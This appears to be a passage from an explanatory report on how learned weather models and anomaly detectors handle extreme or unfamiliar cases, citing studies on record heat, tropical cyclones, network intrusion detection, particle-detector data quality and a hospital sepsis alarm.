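The same selection makes a good cautious forecast look worse than it is. Suppose that on many mornings, given everything we know, the afternoon temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The local record is 40 °C. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should predict 38 °C each time. The table shows how this ideal forecast looks if we select days by what happened later.

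| Days selected | Share of days | Average temperature | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 degrees |
| above 41 °C | 7% | 41.9 °C | 3.9 degrees |
| above 42 °C | 2% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 degrees |

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue against Zhang's interpretation. GraphCast and similar models train to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict an average over the possible outcomes. Even the best possible forecast of this kind falls short by an amount that grows steadily with the margin of the record, so such errors don't prove that the models have reached a limit on extrapolation.

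Zhang and colleagues took two precautions against the dilemma. First, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was still more accurate, but this set was much smaller and included only one learned model.

They also compared recall, or detection rate, with precision, the share of forecast records that occurred. For this test they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual variation, so a model that merely forecast too few records could make up for it. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall, which is better evidence for Zhang's conclusion than the growing errors. However, they checked GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. The choice of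 reference mattered a great deal.

### What changes when models forecast probabilities

All the models in Zhang's comparison are deterministic, so each gives one forecast per starting state. A probabilistic model instead generates an ensemble of possible outcomes. If the existing record is 40 °C and 8 of 50 ensemble members exceed it, the model gives a new record a probability of 16 percent, even if the members average only 38 °C.

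Researchers can score such probabilities without selecting days by outcome. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. In this example the score is 0.71 if the record falls and 0.03 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Averaging over all days counts both missed records and false alarms. Another score also measures how well the model forecasts the size of the excess. For a record r and an observed temperature x, it is

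∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz, from z = r upwards

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z. The second term is 1 if the temperature was at most z and 0 otherwise. This score is called the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or tail score for short.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used both scores to compare four learned ensembles' forecasts for 2022 with those of IFS-ENS. They defined monthly records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021, then raised the threshold further in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. The table shows how much better or worse the learned ensembles' tail scores were than those of IFS-ENS for forecasts two days ahead.

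| Variable | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18 to 34% better | 55 to 62% better |
| Cold | 34 to 41% better | 20 to 42% better |
| Wind | three models 16 to 19% better, one 29% worse | three models better, one 37% worse |

The advantages shrank at longer lead times. For heat at the old record, they were only 2 to 10 percent after ten days.

The heat result at the higher threshold is weak evidence that learned models can predict unprecedented heat. Only 28 cases in the year exceeded that threshold, and some were probably parts of the same heatwave. IFS-ENS had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. That is useful to anyone who has to act on warnings, but on the 28 actual cases, the full forecast distributions of one leading model, WeatherNext 2, scored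 18 percent worse than those of IFS-ENS. The cold result is better evidence, because WeatherNext 2 did better than IFS-ENS in the 203 cases of extreme cold, with an average tail score of 0.38 compared with 0.74.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) covers only heat in 2022, on a finer grid. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record-breaking heat was 24 percent better for WeatherNext 2 than for IFS-ENS, and 21 percent better for GenCast, another Google DeepMind ensemble. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS-ENS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast.

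Many of IFS-ENS's misses came from errors that forecasters can correct. When Wessel and colleagues used its past errors to adjust its average and spread, the share of records it missed entirely fell to between 9 and 16 percent. Weather services often make such corrections before issuing a forecast. The correction improved IFS-ENS's Brier score by 14 percent, but the learned ensembles still scored better.

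Their definition of a record was also less strict for some models than for others. They based the records on data from 1979 to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the heat that counted as record-breaking may therefore have had a local precedent in its training data.

### Which record of the weather to trust

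ERA5 and the operational analysis are both estimates of the weather, and they often differ on extremes. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

The choice of reference dataset affects which model does best. The two learned ensembles clearly did better than IFS-ENS when measured against the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned them, but the results were mixed against ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues found something similar when they repeated Zhang's comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. On heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference for every model, but HRES did better when the reference was the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues had also run a test with a common reference, but they used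 the operational analysis, which favours HRES.

Thermometer readings are a more independent check, although both datasets use them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for record heat were 10 percent better than those of IFS-ENS at 72 hours and 19 percent better at 84 hours. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for IFS-ENS. Some misses are unavoidable, because a station measures one point and a model forecasts an average over a grid cell, but the hottest ensemble member is still not a reliable upper limit.

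### Better cyclone tracks but weak winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and scored how much probability it placed near the storm's actual position. To keep the comparison fair, they used only storms that every model had reproduced in at least ten ensemble members at five or more shared lead times.

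This left 41 storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the track better than IFS-ENS for about 90 percent of them, and GenCast did so for 78 percent. For the earlier storms, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did better 68 percent of the time. The 2025 models also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

However, both FGN and GenCast forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10 percent of the operational analysis on average. One likely cause is that the ERA5 training data underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones. The learned models' storms resembled ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis, which has stronger storms.

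The models did reproduce the tendency of winds to be stronger when pressure is lower. The rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. FGN's training scored each variable separately at each location, so it must have learned this relationship without being directly rewarded for it. Reproducing the tendency is a looser requirement than the force balance that FourCastNet's storms failed to meet, because a model can pair stronger winds with lower pressures and still have the wrong wind speed for a given pressure.

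The tracking result is only limited evidence about extrapolation. Cyclones mostly follow the large-scale winds around them, which are not rare, and even the noTC models tracked Category 5 storms well. Chalumeau and colleagues also included every cyclone that reached hurricane strength, and many of those storms had plenty of precedents. Learned models don't always track cyclones better, either. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble did better than the learned ensembles it was tested against.

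### Generating storms like Hurricane Harvey

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) removed extreme storms from the training data of StormGen, a different kind of model. StormGen generates hourly maps of possible rainfall over southeast Texas so that engineers can test flood defences. It starts from the first hours of a real storm and a description of the storm the user wants, including how long it should last and how hard it should rain.

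For this test, Tsao and colleagues excluded from training all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm. For a typical storm, 34.4 percent of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. For a 40-hour storm, a matching version had to last between 32 and 50 hours. The match did not get systematically worse for more severe storms.

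So a learned model can produce storms beyond the boundary of its training data, which the noTC models could not. But the researchers told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, although they withheld the duration and intensity of the real one. A forecasting model wouldn't have that help, because it has to predict from the current weather whether an extreme storm is coming. The boundary also applied to combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include very long storms and very intense ones separately.

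### How much of the disagreement concerns extrapolation

Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models. Only a handful of the 73 studies they review address such events, and almost all of those use deterministic models. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it excludes the new results on ensembles, which are preprints. Both sets of results can be right for the models tested, but that doesn't explain why they differ.

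Training to minimise average error explains the overly mild forecasts, the low number of forecast records and much of the growth in error with the margin. It doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same cases. In the example with a mean of 38 °C, suppose a physics-based model makes a single run, equally likely to match any of the possible outcomes. On days that later pass 40 °C, those runs would still average 38 °C, and their random scatter would make the typical error larger, about 3.8 degrees compared with 3.2 for the averaged forecast. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as finer detail, a tendency to run hotter or a favourable reference. The gap Zhang found was also widest at short lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is narrowest and averaging should matter least.

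For temperature, the choice of reference seems to explain much of the rest, since changing it reversed the ranking. The operational version of GraphCast did worse than HRES on records from the test year, 2020, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on data from 2016 to 2021. This is another reason to doubt that these errors come purely from extrapolation.

In Van Velthoven's repeat of the 2020 comparison, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models on observed wind records against every reference used, although the learned models did better against ERA5 when both they and HRES had forecast a record. Strong winds occur in small areas, so averaging smooths them out and ERA5 partly misses them. Temperature varies more gradually, which makes its extremes easier to learn. A good result for heat therefore can't replace a test on wind or cyclones.

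Most of the records in these comparisons are also unprecedented only for one place and month. The learned ensembles do better than a rule that copied local history, which would give these records a probability of zero. But they may be using similar weather from another region or season, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai. Their success is evidence against a claim that AI fails beyond local records, but much weaker evidence against the limit claim.

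The noTC experiment is the clearest evidence of a true limit on extrapolation, because the only relevant difference between the models was whether their training data included strong tropical cyclones. Averaging can't explain the noTC model's failure, since the Full and Rand models were trained in the same way and did forecast Category 5 storms. A difference in reference or variable can't explain it either, since all the models were tested in the same way. None of the three studies of learned ensembles repeated this experiment, so it is unknown whether GenCast or WeatherNext 2 would fail in the same way if trained without those storms.

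Giving rare storms more weight in training doesn't help if the training data contains none. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to generate strong storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data. Forecasters can also combine AI and physics-based models directly. Messori and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecasts to drive a detailed regional physics-based model during the July 2023 floods in northern China. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

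## What anomaly detectors find and what they miss

The FourCastNet models trained on data without strong tropical cyclones gave forecasters no sign that their predictions for Hurricane Lee were wrong. A program that flagged the storm as unfamiliar would have been useful even if it couldn't predict how strong the winds would get. Anomaly detectors flag unfamiliar data from computer networks, hospitals, company accounts and scientific instruments. A typical detector scores each observation, and people investigate those that score above a threshold.

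The theorem by Fang and colleagues implies that no detector can recognize everything unfamiliar. Each one relies on an assumption about how anomalies differ from normal data, and tends to miss those that differ in some other way.

### Four kinds of anomaly

A heart rate of 300 beats per minute is a point anomaly, because the value is odd by itself. A heart rate of 150 is normal for someone on a treadmill but odd for someone asleep, so in a sleeping person it is a contextual anomaly.

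In a group anomaly, each reading is normal but the sequence is not. A healthy heart rate varies slightly from moment to moment, so ten minutes at exactly 72 suggests that the monitor has frozen. In a broken relation, variables that are normally correlated stop being so. If the electrodes show a heart rate of 60 and the finger clip shows 90, both values are ordinary, but one of the sensors is probably wrong.

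A detector can find these anomalies only if its input contains the relevant information. If the hospital doesn't record whether the patient is asleep, no method can detect that a reading of 150 is out of place.

### What each method assumes an anomaly looks like

The most direct method is to train a classifier on labelled examples of normal data and known anomalies. This method assumes that future anomalies will resemble the known ones. A classifier trained to detect loose electrodes may miss a frozen monitor. Developers with few real anomalies sometimes create artificial ones by distorting normal data. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction*, explain that this works when real anomalies match the distortions but generalizes poorly to other types.

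Distance methods need no labels. A common one scores each observation by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, on the assumption that anomalies are isolated. This fails when anomalies come in tight groups. If a faulty sensor gives the same wrong reading six times, each of those readings has five neighbours at distance zero and looks normal. Density methods, such as the local outlier factor, compare how crowded the area is around a point and around its neighbours. They can find a point just outside a tight cluster, but they can miss a group of anomalies large enough to form its own cluster.

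An isolation forest cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate an observation from the rest. Suppose a set of heart rates runs from 50 to 150, except for one reading of 300. A random cut between 50 and 300 has a 60 percent chance of falling above 150, which isolates the odd reading at once, while a reading of 80 usually takes many cuts. The method relies on anomalies being few and having unusual values. Each cut uses only one variable, so an odd combination of ordinary values is harder to isolate, especially when there are many variables.

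Reconstruction methods learn to compress and rebuild normal data, then score each observation by the error in the rebuilt version. Suppose the two heart sensors normally agree, so the model stores only their average. It rebuilds readings of 60 and 90 as 75 and 75, and detects the disagreement from the squared error of 15² + 15² = 450. But if both sensors show 300, it rebuilds both values exactly, so the error is zero and it misses the anomaly. Larger networks can have the same fault. Tang and colleagues describe networks that hide parts of a signal and fill them in from the rest. If enough of an anomaly stays visible, such a network can rebuild it accurately and miss it.

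| Method | What gets a high score | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on known cases | cases that resemble a known anomaly | new types |
| Distance or density | points with few close neighbours | anomalies in tight groups |
| Isolation | points that a few random cuts separate | odd combinations of ordinary values |
| Reconstruction | cases that the learned structure rebuilds badly | cases that fit the structure, however extreme |

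Engineers can change these tendencies by changing the input. If they give an isolation forest the difference between the two sensors as an extra variable, the broken relation becomes a single extreme value, which is easy to isolate.

### Irregular entries in company accounts

Real data can contain several types of anomaly at once. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, compared nine unsupervised detectors on the accounts of four companies. They looked at which anomalies each detector ranked in its top 100, because an auditor can examine only a few postings in detail.

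They altered 1.5 percent of the postings to create five types of anomaly: an extreme amount, an extreme payment period, an account never used before, a new contra account (the account on the other side of the posting), and a pair of accounts that occur separately but never together.

On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three reconstruction methods each placed an average of 98 anomalies in their top 100. At least 95.8 of the 98 were new accounts, so the methods found few anomalies of any other type. The nearest-neighbour detector found only 34 anomalies, but they included at least two types. On the smallest ledger it found every extreme amount and payment period but hardly any of the new accounts. The isolation forest and the local outlier factor found few anomalies of any type on the three smaller ledgers.

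All nine detectors missed most of the new contra accounts, largely because of how the researchers coded the data. For most of the detectors, each account had its own column, so a new account stood out as a column that only one posting used. For contra accounts, only the 20 most common had columns, and the rest were represented only by how often they occurred.

Gronewald and colleagues also used a public artificial ledger with 102,429 journal entries and eight types of anomaly. In one type, the entry that settles an invoice refers to an unrelated transaction. The anomaly lies in the relation between entries, but the detectors processed the ledger one line at a time. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked its highest such case 4,641st, and even a classifier trained on labelled anomalies placed none of the 20 cases in its top 1,000. When the researchers counted the fields that differed between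 each settling entry and the entry it referred to, all 20 ranked in the top 1,000.

Rare entries were also often legitimate. For five of the detectors, between 96 and 99 of the first 100 entries were proper transactions on seldom-used accounts. Feedback from a simulated auditor raised the average number of anomalies one system found per 100 reviews from 40 to 68.3, but the number of types it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

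### Leaving one type out of training

To estimate how a trained detector will handle a type of anomaly that nobody has seen, researchers can hide a known type during training. They then measure how many cases of the hidden type the detector finds, repeat this for every type, and average the results:

(1/K) Σ Dₖ

K is the number of types, and Dₖ is the detection rate for type k when the training data contains no examples of it. The false-alarm rate has to stay fixed, because otherwise a detector could find every new type by flagging everything.

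In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran this leave-one-type-out test on a standard collection of network traffic that contains six families of attack. Each item is a flow, which summarizes one connection with 82 measurements such as its duration and packet sizes. Zaro compared a random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, with a convolutional network and a transformer, and set each model's threshold to flag 1 percent of normal flows. When all six families were in the training data, every model detected at least 99.9 percent of the attacks. The table gives the detection rates for families left out of training, averaged over five training runs.

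| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
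| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The averages give every family equal weight. If we weight them by number of flows instead, the random forest detects 85.1 percent and the transformer 37.1 percent, because the two denial-of-service families are so large. The botnet and web-attack figures are very uncertain, since each run tested only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows.

All four models detected distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a server at once. Zaro suggests that these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data. But in the reverse case, the two neural networks missed about 96 percent of ordinary denial-of-service flows after training on the distributed kind.

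Results also varied widely between training runs. The random forest found 81 to 85 percent of unseen port scans in two runs and 23 to 26 percent in the other three. The transformer found 88 percent of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The runs differed in which flows Zaro sampled and in the random choices made during training. All the models did almost perfectly on known attacks, so a company that trained only one would have no way of knowing whether it could also detect unseen attacks.

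Flagging flows at random would find 1 percent of attacks at this threshold, so the random forest clearly learned something that applies beyond the families it trained on. But attack families can share features, so the test can't fully separate extrapolation from recognizing similarities to known families. The transformer's results fit the limit claim better, since the one family it reliably found closely resembled one in its training data.

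The pattern recurred on a second dataset, where the random forest detected an average of 83.3 percent of unseen families and the convolutional network 28.5 percent. Training only on normal traffic did not solve the problem. On the original dataset, an isolation forest trained this way found an average of 10.5 percent of attacks, and a reconstruction network 4.6 percent. Normal traffic includes many odd but harmless flows, and at this threshold an attack is flagged only if it looks stranger than 99 percent of normal traffic. The isolation forest did find 61 percent of port scans, more than the random forest's average for that family.

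### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 network events are attacks, the same rate as the disease in the earlier X-ray example. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,900 normal events raises about 10,000 false alarms. If it detects unseen attacks at the random forest's average rate, it also raises 76 true alarms, so about 1 alarm in 130 is real. At the transformer's rate, it raises 23 true alarms, so about 1 alarm in 440 is real.

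Catching more attacks would barely change this. If a detector caught all 100 attacks at the same false-alarm rate, about 99 percent of its alarms would still be false. For half of the random forest's alarms to be real, it could flag only about one normal event in 13,000. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more attacks.

Detectors may do better in practice than this calculation suggests, because one attack often produces many flows and analysts can group related alarms. A detector that flags a small share of an attack's flows may still reveal the attack. It will miss the attack if it flags none of them, as the convolutional network did with password guessing, which it had not seen in training.

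A detector can have this problem and still have a high AUC, the measure used earlier for the pneumonia detectors. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 for unseen port scans, so an attack usually scored higher than a random normal flow. Yet it detected only 10 percent of these attacks at the 1 percent threshold, because most scored lower than the highest-scoring normal flows.

### Unseen defects in a particle detector

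ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN's particle collider, records data in blocks of about a minute. Physicists discard blocks recorded while part of the equipment was faulty. In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, Wang (2026) tested whether software can find these blocks. Real faults are poorly labelled in the public data, so Wang took real recordings and added eight types of simulated defect, such as a dead region or a cell that produces false signals.

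Wang trained a detector made of decision trees on these defects in earlier data and tested it on later data. He compared it with a simple scan that looks for unusual excesses, deficits and shifts in the recorded distributions and needs no examples of defects. He also trained a version of the detector in which half of the artificial training defects were generic, such as particles missing from a region of random size and position. The table gives detection rates with every threshold set to produce 1 percent false alarms on the test data.

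| Detector | Defect types seen in training | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from specific defects | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| Learned from specific and generic defects | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| Simple scan, no training on defects | 24.7% | 24.7% |

Wang also reports 17.4 percent for the learned detector on unseen types and 24.5 percent for the scan. Both figures use thresholds set on earlier data, as an operator would have to do, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with the 33.8 percent for the detector that also trained on generic defects. The ranking is the same either way.

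Many of the simulated defects were too weak to show up in a one-minute block, so these percentages should not be judged against 100. Even a test that already knew the exact pattern of each defect found only 62.6 percent.

The learned detector failed worst on defects that were easy to see. When part of the system that detects particles called muons lost nearly all its signals, the learned detector found 95 percent of cases if it had trained on this type of defect and none if it hadn't. It also missed almost half of the strongest false-signal defects when it hadn't trained on them. Wang suggests that such large deviations had occurred in its training data only as harmless irregularities, and decision trees don't extrapolate beyond the range of their training data. The detector could therefore rate a more extreme deviation as safer than a moderate one.

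Adding generic defects to the training data largely fixed this problem but lowered performance on known types by about three percentage points. A version trained only on generic defects, with no examples of the eight specific types, found 35.7 percent of all defects. This is good evidence that detectors can find faults without having trained on examples of those exact faults. But Wang warns that the generic defects reflect the same broad ways in which equipment fails, so the tests used unseen patterns rather than entirely new mechanisms.

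The choice of what to treat as normal also mattered. Reconstruction networks trained on many runs of the collider found only 1 to 3 percent of defects, because ordinary differences between runs were often larger than the changes a defect caused. The better detectors compared each block with the rest of its own run, so they cannot detect a fault that lasts for the whole run. In one run that ATLAS had certified as good, every event that Wang read carried an error flag from one of the instruments.

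### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can be wrong about an unfamiliar input and still report near-certainty. A classifier with two answers usually computes a score s and converts it into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent, and a score of 10 gives 99.995 percent. The formula has no option for inputs that belong to neither class. Beyond the training data, a ReLU network's score continues in a straight line, so it can keep growing as inputs become less like that data. A probability near 100 percent then means that the input is far from the boundary between the two classes, but it may not resemble the training examples of either.

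Ankit Gupta and Christoph Adami of Michigan State University studied this problem in *Can AI Detect Life?* (2026). Researchers have proposed using machine learning to look for signs of life in samples from other planets, which may contain molecules unlike those on Earth. Gupta and Adami used a simulated world called Avida, whose organisms are short computer programs that count as alive if they can copy themselves. According to Universe Today (2026), they trained a network on tens of thousands of programs, and it told living from non-living ones with 99.7 percent accuracy.

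They then took a program that the network had correctly classified as non-living and changed it step by step, making sure that it still couldn't copy itself. After as few as 150 queries, the network classified the changed program as alive with 100 percent confidence. This worked from every starting program they tried.

The experiment shows that the network's confidence can be worthless, but it doesn't give an error rate for a real mission. Gupta and Adami searched for programs that would fool the network, whereas samples on a planet wouldn't be selected that way. Adami argues that a space probe would have a substantial chance of encountering a sample that fools the network because so many sequences can do so. But even a very large number of sequences can be a tiny share of all possible ones, and the chance of encountering one depends on what chemistry produces.

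One possible safeguard is a second model that estimates how probable each input is and flags the improbable ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed how this can fail. They trained models to estimate the likelihood of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave them pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles, so a detector that flagged low likelihoods would have accepted the house numbers.

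This can happen because the most likely single image isn't a typical one. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 colour values varies independently around an average, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The likelihood of an image is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ zᵢ²)

where zᵢ is the distance of colour value i from its average. In a typical image the sum is about 3,072. In a plain image with every value at its average, the sum is zero, so its likelihood is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher. But a random draw would practically never produce that plain image, just as a thousand tosses of a coin that favours heads would hardly ever give a thousand heads.

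The pictures of house numbers had a similar average colour to the training photographs but less variation, which put them closer to the plain image. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that making an ordinary photograph greyer raised its likelihood. A detector that flagged unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would catch the house numbers, but it would miss unfamiliar images whose likelihoods fell in the normal range.

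### Diseases and anomaly types that were new to the detector

Detectors have also found types of anomalies that were not in their training data. In *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied tissue samples from the stomach and colon. The ten most common findings made up about 90 percent of cases, and the rest included 56 less common diseases, many of them cancers. A hospital would struggle to collect enough examples of each of these diseases to train a classifier.

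The researchers instead trained models only on the common findings and tested whether they would flag the uncommon diseases as anomalies. The best model reached an AUC of 0.950 for stomach samples and 0.910 for colon samples. It also worked on images from other scanners and hospitals. This is evidence against the claim that a system can find only the diseases it was trained on.

We can't tell from the AUC how many uncommon diseases the model would find at a fixed false-alarm rate. XGBoost had almost the same AUC for unseen port scans, yet missed 90 percent of them at the 1 percent threshold. But a hospital can accept a much higher false-alarm rate than a network operator, because uncommon findings make up about a tenth of its cases. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other samples. In 1,000 samples it raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so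 almost half of the flagged samples are uncommon findings.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AnomSeer*, found a similar kind of success with multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL to find and explain anomalies in line charts, using 3,200 artificial charts with four types of anomaly: isolated points, values out of range, changes of trend and changes of frequency. The models learned partly from worked explanations based on standard statistical methods.

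The researchers then tested the models on shapelet anomalies, in which a stretch of the curve has the wrong shape. The AnomSeer training had included no examples of this type, but the models detected them with high accuracy. The original Qwen models may have seen charts with odd shapes in their earlier training, and shapelet anomalies are among the easier types in that benchmark.

A new type of anomaly isn't always harder to locate than one the model trained on. The smaller AnomSeer model trained on four types, and scored 59 out of 100 for locating changes in frequency but about 85 to 88 for the other three. Changes in frequency can be hard to see on a line chart, while a misshapen stretch may be obvious.

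Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026), in *Jev-IDS*, report another good result, this time for network attacks. They used Jev, a pretrained model that answers set questions with probabilities, and gave it written descriptions of broad traffic categories with one labelled example of each. Jev then detected 83.8 percent of attacks whose specific type was missing from the examples. This is higher than the averages in Zaro's test, but the figures aren't comparable. The pilot used only 300 flows and didn't fix the false-alarm rate, and a new type of attack could still belong to a category described to the model.

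### Whether any method covers every type

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 anomaly detection algorithms on 57 datasets. Among the methods that use no labels, none was statistically better than the others overall, and the best choice depended on the type of anomaly. The local outlier factor did best on points slightly out of place in their surroundings, and a nearest-neighbour method on points far from everything else. In tests with only one type of anomaly, the best method without labels could beat methods trained on labelled anomalies.

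*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from some of the same researchers, examined what happens when labelled anomalies cover only some of the types. It included more than 700,000 experiments with 36 algorithms on 61 datasets, and found that even a few labels can help a lot. When 1 percent of the anomalies in tables of data had labels, a specialized method called DevNet scored 0.555 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with a median of 0.365 for methods without labels.

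That advantage depended on the test anomalies being of the same types as those in training. In one test, the known anomalies were very different from normal data and the unknown ones were more subtle. DevNet and similar methods did best when all the test anomalies were of known types, but their performance fell sharply as the share of unknown types grew. In a dataset of metal nuts, DevNet gave high anomaly scores to the known defects but to almost none of the unknown ones, even when these were close to the known ones.

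General-purpose classifiers lost less accuracy, as did tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new one without further training. Some reconstruction methods lost almost no accuracy as the share of unknown types grew, because they had modelled the normal data, but their scores were usually low throughout. Yao and colleagues found that no method did best in every setting.

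### When combining detectors helps

Different methods miss different types of anomaly, so using several and investigating whatever any of them flags can catch more anomalies, but it also produces more false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of normal events, and never the same ones, together they wrongly flag 2 percent. To get back to 1 percent, engineers have to raise both thresholds, and each detector then finds fewer anomalies.

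Wang found that adding the scan to a trained detector can help or hurt. Adding it to the detector trained on specific defects raised detection of unseen types from 17.9 to 22.5 percent. It also corrected the worst error on strong false-signal defects, raising detection from 54 to 100 percent. But the combination found fewer unseen defects than the scan alone, and detection of known types fell from 43.2 to 39.2 percent. When Wang added the scan to the detector also trained on generic defects, detection of unseen types fell from 33.8 to 27.1 percent. The scan probably found few defects that this better detector had missed, but it used up part of the allowance for false alarms.

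Tang and colleagues combined two methods more closely in a system called CoAD. One classifier, trained on four kinds of artificial distortion, marks suspicious parts of a signal. A reconstruction network then masks those parts most heavily and fills in what normal data would look like. A second classifier examines the difference between the original and the reconstruction, which may reveal an anomaly even if it doesn't match any of the four distortions. Tang and colleagues report that CoAD did better than 24 existing methods across 314 datasets. This overall result doesn't show how well the system handles anomalies unlike the distortions it was trained on.

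A simple combination of detectors might work when they find different types of anomaly. On the second-smallest company ledger, the nearest-neighbour detector found about half of the extreme amounts and payment periods, while the reconstruction methods found every new account. An auditor who took 50 postings from each list would probably see more types than one who took 100 from either. But no combination of these detectors could reliably find the invoices settled against unrelated transactions, because none of them compared one entry with another.

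## Failures in deployed systems and failures too rare for testing

Researchers planted or held back most of the anomalies in these detector tests. In daily use, systems encounter unusual cases that nobody arranged. The evidence on how they handle these cases comes from hospital audits, regulators' files and operators' own reports.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the program. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this first version was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so it used the same facts, with the same weights, at every hospital.

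In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the alarm, a test at a hospital by people who hadn't built the model. It was one of several that found the alarm poorly predicted which patients would develop sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the orders are a shortcut, like the clues on chest X-rays that revealed the hospital.

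Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can fit it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. All four had fitted it locally. For each system, the researchers set the alarm threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

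| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they came too early | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and did worse everywhere, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also held up better when the researchers counted only warnings that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

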